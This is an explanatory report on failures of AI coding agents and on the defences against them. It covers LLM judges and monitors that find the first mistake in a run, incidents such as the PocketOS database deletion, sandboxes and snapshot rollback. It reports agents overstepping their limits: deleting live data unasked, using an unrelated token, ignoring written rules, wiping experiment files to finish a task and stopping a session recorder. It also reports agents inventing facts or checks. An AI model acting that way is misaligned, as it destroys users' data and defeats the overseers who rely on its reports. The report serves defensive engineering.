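Source records were the control that most often addressed the failure directly, because agents had invented a fact, a result or a check in about a quarter of the runs. For the renamed account, Wang and colleagues suggest a contract that forbids changes to the user directory, a check on the recipient of each message, and a stall rule that alerts someone after an agent spends a few identical turns waiting.

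Restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. In some runs, for example, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the question, and restoring the team to the moment before it started work would not have changed that. In the remaining four runs, the error had spread to state shared by several agents, so restoring one agent would not have removed it. Restoring an agent therefore often has to be combined with a correction, such as a new instruction or a fact from outside the run.

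These figures are judgements about what a control could have done, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The language model that annotated the runs placed the mistake within one step of the human-labelled one in 59% of the Who&When runs, which is moderate support at best. Because almost none of the runs changed an outside system, 35 in 95 is probably too optimistic for agents that send payments or emails.

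### Finding the first mistake automatically

The 74% figure for an independent judge rests on the assumption that the judge would recognise the evidence on reading it. Rahman and colleagues tested whether current models can do this. They gave six models complete runs from TRAVERSE, a benchmark built from their human-labelled data, and asked each model to name the first wrong step or answer that there was none. The first four columns below show how often each model found the first mistake in runs that contained one. The last two show how often it reported a mistake in software runs that had one and in those that did not; the share for runs without a mistake is calculated from the published precision and recall.

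| Judge | Software: exact step | Software: within 3 steps | Computer use: exact step | Computer use: within 3 steps | Flawed software runs flagged | Clean software runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 74% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 66% | 39% |
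| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 32% | 17% |

No judge found the exact step in more than a third of either kind of run. Human annotators did not always agree on the step, so a perfect score was impossible. Near misses would often be good enough for someone debugging. The high rate of false alarms is a bigger obstacle to using such a judge to stop runs.

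Rahman and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a run contains a mistake is much easier than locating it, but the best judges' detection scores were only slightly higher than a rule that flags every run would get. The scores are F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged runs that are flawed) and recall R (the share of flawed runs that the judge flags) as 2PR/(P + R). The best judges scored 69.9% on software and 88.2% on computer use. Flagging every run would score about 68% and 86%, because 51% of the software runs and 75% of the computer-use runs in the benchmark were flawed.

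These judges read finished runs, but to prevent damage, a monitor has to recognise the mistake while the run is still going. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asked whether it had already passed the point of no recovery. The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point. Recall rose to 28.8% when the monitor was also given the task's main requirements, and from 3% to 22% for failures in which the agent had ignored a requirement. Even so, the monitor flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no recovery.

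A specialised model may do better. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with a label for every step. Scout first learned to imitate written explanations of the labels, then practised on its own analyses and received a reward for accurate ones. Because about 91% of the steps in the training data are correct, the reward had to discourage Scout from labelling every step as correct. Averaging the recall for correct steps and the recall for wrong steps would give a model that did this a score of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, even though it found no mistakes. For flawed runs, Rahman and colleagues therefore multiplied the two recalls, which gives that model 1 × 0 = 0. A smaller part of the reward depended on whether the verdict on the whole run was right.

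Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located mistakes more accurately than the much larger general-purpose judges on 258 runs held back from training. It also worked on biological data analysis, which was not in its training data.

Scout then chose the best of several finished attempts at the same task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on the SWE-bench Verified set of software repairs, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biology tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, success was 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8% on SWE-bench. Choosing an attempt requires only one score for the whole run, so the gain does not measure how well Scout locates mistakes.

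The method also requires several complete attempts at every task, about five on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench. This is practical when the operator can discard the rejected attempts, but five attempts at the refund could send five payments before Scout had compared the attempts.

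## How a wrong action becomes hard to reverse

A mistake can be permanent even if someone notices it at once. To reverse it, the operator needs a record of the earlier state and the authority to restore that state, and one wrong action can destroy the record along with the data. Repair gets harder once other people or programs have acted on the wrong state, and they have more time to do so if nobody notices the mistake for days.

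### Deleting what an undo needs

Renaming a file is easy to reverse because its contents still exist. Deleting or overwriting it can be reversed only if an earlier version was saved. Programmers usually rely on Git, a program that records past versions of a project, but Git normally keeps that record in a folder inside the project, so deleting the whole project folder deletes the record too.

In September 2026 a developer lost both a project and much of its Git history. The developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing stock-options data and to work only on copies. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The last one had to replace an old test copy containing 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another place on the disk, in this case to the live files.

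The agent wrote its own clean-up script, which protected the junctions but not the folders beneath them, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live. It also deleted the file contents stored in Git's folder but left the list of file names, so Git could list thousands of missing files but couldn't restore any of them. The developer had no copy on a remote server. Both articles rely on the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

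An agent can also lose the old state when a tool erases it and rebuilds it incorrectly. In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases. One Prisma command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties before replaying past changes. The agent gave this command the address of the live database. Prisma reset all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated instructions that left out two of the tables.

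The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site. The address was valid, like the swapped customer number in the refund example, so a format check would have accepted it.

### Backups that disappear with the original

A backup helps only against events that do not also destroy the backup. Suppose that in a given year an operator has a 1% chance of losing the original and a 1% chance of losing the backup. If the two losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If a single command can delete both, the chance may be as high as 1 in 100.

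In early 2026, an AI agent wiped the live systems of a course platform while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. As Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the agent did this by running a command in Terraform, a program that can create or destroy a whole setup of servers, networks and databases at once. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which meant the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete.

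The recovery snapshots were deleted along with the database, according to Tom's Hardware. Grigorev had wanted the new site to share the course platform's setup to avoid paying for a second one, though Claude had advised against sharing. Grigorev eventually got the database back.

In November 2026, an agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The professor recovered the files from Dropbox, a file-storage service that held separate copies.

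### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was the coding program Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder described the incident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The company that hosted the database, Railway, later published its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Together they give this sequence:

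1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the environment where PocketOS tries out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a string that a program presents instead of a password, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
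4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's system deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.
5. The backups attached to the volume became unavailable too. The newest backup that PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

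Crane then asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the missing check fits what Zhao and colleagues found in failed command-line runs, where unverified assumptions were the most common cause of failure.

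Written rules did not stop the agent. It quoted one that banned destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. A request to a hosting company is not a Git command, but the rule's purpose clearly covers it. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice to the model, and that the token system and the hosting company's interface have to enforce the limits.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, tokens could be restricted to one workspace, project or environment, but this choice was not obvious when creating a token, and PocketOS ended up with one that covered its whole account. These restrictions limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab mentions none that would have limited this kind of token to changing domains. A token restricted to the live environment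 might therefore still have been able to delete the live volume.

Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Either way, PocketOS could not restore them without Railway's help.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not say whether recovery was possible. PocketOS went back to the three-month-old backup, and early press reports treated the newer data as lost. On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered that data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Railway told ABC News that its engineers had used off-site disaster backups, according to Hoodline (2026). Railway keeps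 these copies in case of events such as hardware failures and natural disasters, even for customers who have not set up backups.

A single change at any of the five links would probably have prevented the loss or made it much smaller:

| Link in the chain | Change that would have broken it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion as the fix | The harness pauses at a credential error and alerts a person | The person corrects the login details |
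| It found a token in an unrelated file | The agent can read only files and credentials for staging | The agent has no token for the live system |
| A token for domains could delete volumes | The token permits only changes to domains | Railway rejects the request |
| One request deleted the volume at once | Railway delays the deletion and lets the customer cancel it | A short outage |
| The backups went with the volume | PocketOS keeps a daily copy elsewhere, under separate credentials | PocketOS loses up to a day of data |

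The pause at a credential error is probably the least dependable of these changes, because it covers only one of the many reasons an agent might delete something. The restrictions on files and tokens would work whatever the reason. The last two changes reduce the damage after a deletion has happened.

Railway has since made the change in the fourth row. It now delays every deletion requested through its API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, and also delays the deletion of the backups.

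This would not help if an agent emptied the database and left the volume in place. A later Railway customer, docrocket-mad, reports doing this by accident in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The command `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The customer had to ask Railway to search the disaster backups it had used to recover PocketOS's data.

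An undo can also fail. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer describes trying to rescue a volume during the 48 hours before its permanent deletion. The customer attached it to a service and its status was "Ready", but it still had a deletion date and the customer could not open the files. The volume held only development data.

### Effects in systems that someone else controls

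Railway hosted the PocketOS volume, so Railway's rules determined whether the deletion was final. Eleven days earlier, another customer had sent the same kind of request. Two volumes were in conflict and the database would not start, so the customer deleted one, which turned out to hold the live data (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

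The reply did not mention the disaster backups, and it is unclear whether they could have saved this customer's data. A customer cannot restore from copies that only the provider can reach, so if there is no other copy, recovery depends on what the provider has kept and whether its staff are willing to look for it.

The outside organisation cannot undo some effects either. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* summarises, in Russian, a report by Anthropic on unintended actions by Claude in other organisations' systems. In one case, Claude sent the police a false tip about a murder. In another, agents submitted 20 incomplete, false visa applications through the US State Department's website. Anthropic could withdraw the tip or the applications, but it could not give back the time officials had already spent on them.

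### When others have already acted

The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The database restored from the old backup was missing rental businesses that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months, but Stripe still had them as customers and kept billing them. Both systems were working normally, but their records no longer matched. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

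The recovered data probably needed some merging too. By the time Railway returned it, the rental businesses had been working from the old backup for about two days. The recovered database would be missing any bookings they entered in that time, and the old backup was missing the previous three months of bookings, so using only one of them would have lost data.

An operator who restores an earlier copy of the data also loses every correct change made since that copy. To keep those changes, the operator has to separate them from the wrong ones, and some of the correct ones may depend on the mistake. In the refund example, the shop could reopen the closed account by restoring yesterday's records, but it would lose every order other customers placed today.

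### Discovery after the deadline

PocketOS noticed the deletion within minutes because its service stopped working. A volume that staff use once a month could be missing for weeks before anyone looked for it, and most ways of undoing a change work only for a limited time. If permanent deletion is delayed by 48 hours, a volume that an agent deletes at 6 p.m. on Friday is gone for good at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office.

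Backups also expire. If a company makes a copy every night and keeps each one for 30 days, it can still restore deleted data if it discovers the deletion after 20 days. After 31 days, every remaining copy dates from after the deletion. A wrong value is more dangerous here than a missing database, because nothing stops working and each new backup includes the error.

A wrong action is especially likely to be discovered late when the agent finishes its task, because nobody has a reason to review a successful run. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It cleared the largest directory it could find and completed the build, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost.

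### Harm inside successful runs

To find such cases, Rahman and colleagues audited all their runs, including the solved ones, for unsafe actions. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to assess whether each suspicious action was necessary and reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. The model classified 65 actions as unsafe. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

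The most common destructive actions were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). Many of these actions came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space and cleared files to keep going. One agent deleted packages its own environment needed. Another stopped the process recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

A scan for dangerous keywords missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Rahman and colleagues do not analyse why, but overwritten files are a likely reason. A command that saves a result under an existing file name contains no word such as "delete", and it looks the same whether the old file was worthless or irreplaceable. To tell the difference, a checker has to know what the file contained and whether another copy exists.

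The human annotators' step labels would not have revealed the problem either, because 54% of the unsafe actions were in steps marked as correct. The annotators counted a step as an error only if it led away from a solution, and deleting somebody's experiment to free disk space can help the agent reach one. A monitor trained on these labels would learn to overlook the same damage.

The number of unsafe actions is less certain than their characteristics, because a second model produced similar descriptions but a different count. Depending on the model, between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, or about 0.3% to 1.2% of the roughly 1,150 solved runs that the study's figures imply.

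### Why incident counts give no rate

Calculating how often agents cause damage requires both the number of runs that caused damage and the total number of runs. Collections of incidents give only an incomplete count of the damaging runs. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Nobody knows how many runs these cases came from. The rate would be about 1 in 5,300 if there were a million runs, and about 1 in 5.3 million if there were a billion. Cyera also sells products that protect companies from their agents, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look large.

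The number of incidents is also uncertain. Companies have good reasons not to disclose their accidents, and people are more likely to post about a spectacular loss than about one they quickly repaired. Incident collections also repeat press errors. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces an early article about PocketOS that gives the wrong date and omits Railway's recovery of the data. The database's own summary, in *Railway API*, gives the right date and includes the recovery, but a reader who finds only the article would count the loss as permanent.

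Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent was involved. In autumn 2026, the finished edit of a Swedish reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, disappeared from its production company's server a few weeks before the premiere. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The backup system had also failed. Only the raw footage survived, so the company has to edit the whole season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027, as Digital Trends reports in *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

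Rahman and colleagues' audit found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, so at most 2.6% of the runs contained one. But these were benchmark tasks, which agents attempted without the access controls or human supervision that a company might use, and most of the models were at least a generation older than those on sale at the end of 2026. The rate for agents at work in companies could be higher or lower.

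## Sandboxes: what they confine and what they cost to run

To delete the live volume, the PocketOS agent had to read an unrelated file and send a request over the network. A sandbox can restrict both file and network access. It acts on the running program, so its limits hold regardless of the command the model wrote or the assumptions behind it.

### Who refuses a request

A program cannot open a file or a network connection on its own. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, and each such request is a system call. Most sandboxes act at this point. Suppose an agent's script tries to overwrite a file outside the project folder:

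1. The harness starts the script under a rule that lists the folders it may write to.
2. The script makes a system call to open the file for writing.
3. The kernel finds that the file is in none of the listed folders and returns an error code. The file does not change.
4. The script prints the error, and the harness adds it to the model's context.

Any program that the script starts is under the same rule.

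Network connections often go through a further check, because operators want to permit sites by name and the kernel deals in numerical addresses. Claude Code directs sandboxed traffic to a proxy, a small program outside the sandbox that relays connections and compares each host name with a list. As Anthropic documents, the command gets a different error depending on what it tried:

| What the command tries | Who refuses | Typical result on Linux |
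|---|---|---|
| Replace a file outside the permitted folders | The kernel | "Read-only file system" |
| Connect through the proxy to an unlisted host | The proxy | A prompt for the user, or a 403 response (access refused) |
| Connect without using the proxy | The kernel | "Network is unreachable", or a failed name lookup |

Agents respond to error messages more reliably than to wrong values, so an agent is more likely to notice a mistake if the sandbox blocks it. But a failed name lookup inside the sandbox looks just like an ordinary outage, and the agent may mistake it for one. When the proxy blocks a connection, Claude Code adds the name of the refused host to the command's result. The agent may then retry the command outside the sandbox, usually after a person or a second model approves it, unless the operator has turned this option off.

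### Why file and network limits depend on each other

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They cannot reach any host until the user permits one. They can, however, read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. The settings below, adapted from examples in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, go in the project's settings file and are stricter:

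```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"]
    }
  }
}
```

The two file settings hide the user's home folder except for the project. The network setting allows access to one site, from which JavaScript projects download packages. With `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code does not start if the sandbox cannot run; by default, it runs commands without one. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox.

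Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs both a network limit and a file limit. Without a network limit, a command could send any file it can read to any address. This can happen by accident, for instance if an agent sends a debugging service a log that contains a key. Without a file limit, a command could change files that other programs load later, such as the shell's start-up script, and those programs may have full network access. For the same reason, the sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's own settings files even inside the working folder.

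Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules, so the sandbox's `denyRead` setting does not stop the Read tool. Users who want one boundary around everything have to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper, according to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*.

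Some software does not work inside the sandbox. Docker is incompatible with it, and most database drivers cannot connect because they do not use the proxy. On macOS, some command-line tools, such as Terraform, may fail to verify security certificates. A user can exempt a tool from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's built-in Linux environment.

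### Four levels of isolation

Claude Code's sandbox restricts an ordinary process. Containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines further separate a program from the machine it runs on, the host. Any of these boundaries can have flaws, and the more a sandbox shares with the host, the more code must be free of flaws to keep the program confined.

Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, measured how long containers, the user-space kernel gVisor and two kinds of small virtual machine took to start on one computer, with all software already downloaded. Both work for Edera, which makes a competing virtual-machine system. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, measured process rules and containers on a different computer. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports gVisor's overhead for agents in healthcare.

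| Level | Shared with the host | Start-up time | Running cost | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process (Sandlock) | Kernel and permitted files | About 5 ms | No measurable slowdown in a database test | Tools need access to their temporary folders |
| Container (Docker) | Kernel | 572 ms | 24% lower throughput in the same test | Runs most Linux software |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Kernel, for fewer kinds of request | 684 ms | File reads 20–40% slower, 2–5 ms per new connection | Lacks some system calls |
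| Small virtual machine (Kata, Firecracker) | Hardware and the software that manages the machines | 1.9 s (Kata), 2.4 s (Firecracker) | Kata took at least 1.6 times as long as Docker to compile Linux | Usually needs special processor features |

Sandlock confines a process with rules enforced by the kernel and a supervisor, which is a separate process outside the sandbox. The kernel enforces rules that never depend on what the program does, such as the list of permitted folders. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on the particular request, such as whether a connection's destination is permitted. It reads the destination once, checks its own copy and makes the connection itself, so the program cannot change the address after the check. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the request.

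This division saves time because checking calls in a separate process is slow. In *SysComb* (2026), one of the simplest system calls took 166 nanoseconds normally and between 2,658 and 12,019 nanoseconds when a separate monitor checked it. With Sandlock's default rules, which stay mostly in the kernel, the Redis database handled 75,200 writes per second, compared with 75,500 without a sandbox. When the supervisor had to check every network message, the time for a message and its reply rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. This added time would be negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each model response.

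*ActPlane* (2026), which also enforces rules in the operating system, likewise found small slowdowns. With 32 rules active, replaying recorded agent actions took 1.9% longer and compiling Linux took 6.5% longer. Sandlock's figures come from a single workstation, and Wang and Zheng tried only a handful of common tools. They recommend a virtual machine when hostile programs from different customers share a computer.

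A **container** gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program's system calls still go to the host's kernel. Containers use little enough memory to run in large numbers. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, and 512 of them together used 5% of one large server's memory.

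**User-space kernels.** gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls, while a companion process, the Gofer, provides access to files. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, ordinary memory use adds no overhead, so the slowdown depends on how often a program makes system calls. In Moore and Zenla's web-server test, the time rose from 15 ms with Docker to 220 ms with gVisor. In the healthcare deployment, an extra 2 to 5 ms per connection hardly mattered because the model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond.

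*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor supports fewer programs than Docker because it does not implement every system call. Engineers can reduce this problem, but it takes work. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes fixes for problems that real workloads revealed, and more than 74,000 side-by-side comparisons with ordinary containers.

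A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and only a few simulated devices. *Tide* (2026) describes microVMs as the usual choice on hosted agent platforms, where one computer serves many customers. MicroVMs normally need processor features that many rented cloud servers do not offer.

Published start-up times for microVMs vary widely, partly because they include different steps. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, whereas Moore and Zenla's 2.4 seconds includes starting a container inside the machine. On hosted services, a microVM can start faster than a container. LogRocket's *Comparing AI agent sandbox platforms* measured 717 ms to create a sandbox at E2B, which uses Firecracker, 742 ms at Daytona, which uses Docker by default, and 2,437 ms at Modal, which uses gVisor. How a provider prepares its sandboxes seems to affect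 start-up time at least as much as the level of isolation does.

SideKernel is a microVM for running Claude Code on a Mac. According to Prasakis (2026), each session starts a new Linux machine and connects it to the user's current folder. The user's Claude credentials stay outside the machine, where a proxy adds them to requests to the model. The user can block all network traffic except those requests, but cannot then allow other individual sites.

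Prasakis checked SideKernel for 23 features related to common complaints about sandboxes, such as trouble sharing files. It had 19, as did Docker's microVM product, while three other microVM sandboxes had 12 each. However, Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and did not measure start-up time or running speed. Because the sandbox runs Linux, an agent inside it cannot test native Mac applications.

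Stronger isolation does not by itself limit what an agent may do. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) points out that a Kata microVM protects the host's kernel but does not filter network traffic, while a network policy filters traffic but does not protect the kernel. A separate kernel matters most when a program may be hostile, but the lists of permitted folders and hosts matter more for ordinary mistakes.

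### Waiting for a sandbox to start

In the tasks that *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured, starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, and the model's reasoning took 40–45%. If the harness starts a new sandbox for each tool call, the start-up delays add up over the run. *SpecBox* (2026) reduces them by starting the sandbox that the agent will probably need next while the model is still writing its request. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes keeping a pool of sandboxes ready for new sessions.

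A harness can also keep one sandbox for the whole run, but the operator then pays for it while it waits for the model. *TideSand* (2026) reports that the price of sandboxes stayed fairly flat over the previous year while the price of equally capable models fell sharply, so sandboxes now make up more of the bill. Operators can save money by running more sandboxes on each computer, but the sandboxes may slow one another down. An agent trying to make a program faster might blame its own change for a delay that a neighbouring sandbox caused. TideSand's scheduler is designed to share the hardware without distorting these speed measurements.

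Even after a sandbox has started, a program may have to load software packages before it can do anything. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, shorten this wait for Python scripts running in gVisor. Readie saves copies of sandboxes in which common packages are already in memory. These are snapshots, but their purpose is a fast start rather than undoing a mistake. When a script arrives, Readie estimates the start-up time from each snapshot and picks the fastest:

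T = t₀ + αM + R

Here t₀ is the fixed time to create a sandbox (0.32 seconds in the tests), M is the snapshot's size in megabytes, α is the time to restore each megabyte (0.0031 seconds), and R is the time to load the packages that the snapshot lacks. A sandbox restored from a 100 MB snapshot with every necessary package would therefore take about 0.63 seconds to start.

A snapshot with more packages preloaded takes longer to restore, even for scripts that do not use them. Suppose a package takes up 100 MB and takes 2 seconds to load. Including it in the snapshot adds 0.31 seconds to every script and saves 2 seconds for each script that uses it, so it reduces total running time only if more than about 16% of scripts use it.

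Sivaraman and colleagues chose 33 snapshots on the basis of about 15,300 data-science scripts and tested them on 1,535 others. Every method had 15 GB of storage. Dividing their totals by the number of scripts gives these averages:

| Method | Start-up | Start-up and running | Start-up on unfamiliar scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install packages on demand | 17.1 s | 23.1 s | 19.9 s |
| One large image with common packages | 4.9 s | 11.1 s | 6.1 s |
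| A separate snapshot for each set of packages | 2.3 s | 9.1 s | 3.8 s |
| Readie | 0.8 s | 6.9 s | 1.9 s |

The unfamiliar scripts came from a different agent that had no information about the original collection. Readie was still the fastest method on these scripts, but its average start-up time more than doubled.

The researchers also recorded an agent's code on 1,084 data-analysis tasks and replayed it in Readie and in the sandboxes supplied with the benchmarks. Total start-up time fell from 1.23 hours to 0.14, and total time including running the code fell from 4.40 hours to 3.35, a saving of about 3.5 seconds per task. The replay left out the model's processing time, so the relative saving would be smaller in a live run.

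### Damage inside the limits

A sandbox's limits have to be wide enough for the agent to do its task, and many wrong actions fit inside them.

An agent that repairs a project needs to change the project's files, so it can normally delete them too. Prasakis lists among SideKernel's accepted risks that the agent may destroy anything in the connected folder. The virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because the folder is the user's real one. The agent that deleted the only copy of a long experiment's data to free disk space could have done the same inside a sandbox that let it write to that directory, and only a backup made beforehand could have restored the data.

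File limits do help when the valuable files are outside the folders the agent can write to. The September clean-up script might have failed harmlessly if a sandbox had made the live files read-only. But that project was on Windows, where Claude Code's sandbox does not run natively.

Network limits leave a similar gap, because the refund agent's permitted list has to include the payment service. Claude Code's proxy reads the host name but, by default, not the contents of an encrypted request. Sandlock can also restrict the type of request and the web path, for example by letting an agent read from a service but not delete anything. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the sandboxed programs trust Sandlock's certificate. Even then, a refund to customer 4871 may differ from one to customer 4817 only in the number, and a sandbox cannot check which customer asked for it.

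A credential that an agent can reach can turn a small mistake into a large one, as happened at PocketOS. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to name each file or hide whole folders, as the settings above do. Claude Code can also mask a credential by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value only in requests to permitted hosts. In Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code, a proxy holds the Git credentials and checks requests, for example to make sure the agent is changing only its assigned branch.

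Masking stops an agent from revealing a credential but not from using it. If PocketOS had masked its token but allowed requests to Railway, the proxy would have added the real token to the request that deleted the volume.

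## Snapshots and rollback of local state

A sandbox cannot protect the files that an agent needs to change. An operator can protect them by saving a copy before the agent acts and restoring it if something goes wrong. A run may contain hundreds of commands, so the harness needs a rule for when to save and when to restore.

### Save, run, then keep or restore

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, borrows such a rule from databases. Each tool call either takes full effect or leaves the files as they were:

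1. **Classify the command.** The harness runs read-only commands such as `ls` straight away. It refuses commands on a list of destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /`, which deletes the whole file system. Commands that may change something go on to step 2.
2. **Save the state** by copying the working folder.
3. **Execute the command** and read its exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. Zero means that the program reports no error.
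4. **Keep or restore.** If the code is zero, the harness keeps the changes and deletes the saved copy. Otherwise it restores the copy and tells the agent that it has rolled the state back.

Suppose an agent installs a Python package that needs newer versions of three libraries. The installer replaces two of them, runs out of disk space and exits with code 1. The project now has two new libraries and one old one, which may not work together. If the harness took a snapshot before the install, and it included the folder containing the libraries, the harness can restore the two old versions and the agent can try something else in a project that still runs. Otherwise, the agent has to find out which versions were there before.

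Yan tested a small prototype on a project folder of about 250 MB, with 20 attempts in each of four categories: read-only commands, forbidden commands, commands that failed and valid changes. All 80 attempts ended as intended. This is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed 14% of the time in one category would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20 attempts.

The snapshot raised the time for a package installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 1.82 seconds, or 39%. Yan reports the overhead as 14.5%, which would be right if the same 1.82 seconds were added to an operation that took about 12.6 seconds.

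### Copying and copy-on-write

Most of the added time in Yan's test came from copying the folder. At the same speed, a 10 GB folder would add about 73 seconds to every command that might change something. Nearly all of that copying is unnecessary. In the code-repair runs that *DeltaBox* analyses, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process memory.

Copy-on-write avoids duplicating unchanged data by letting the saved and live versions share it. When a program changes something, the system writes the change to a new place and leaves the old data intact. Taking a snapshot therefore uses almost no time or storage, and the storage needed later depends on how much the agent changes.

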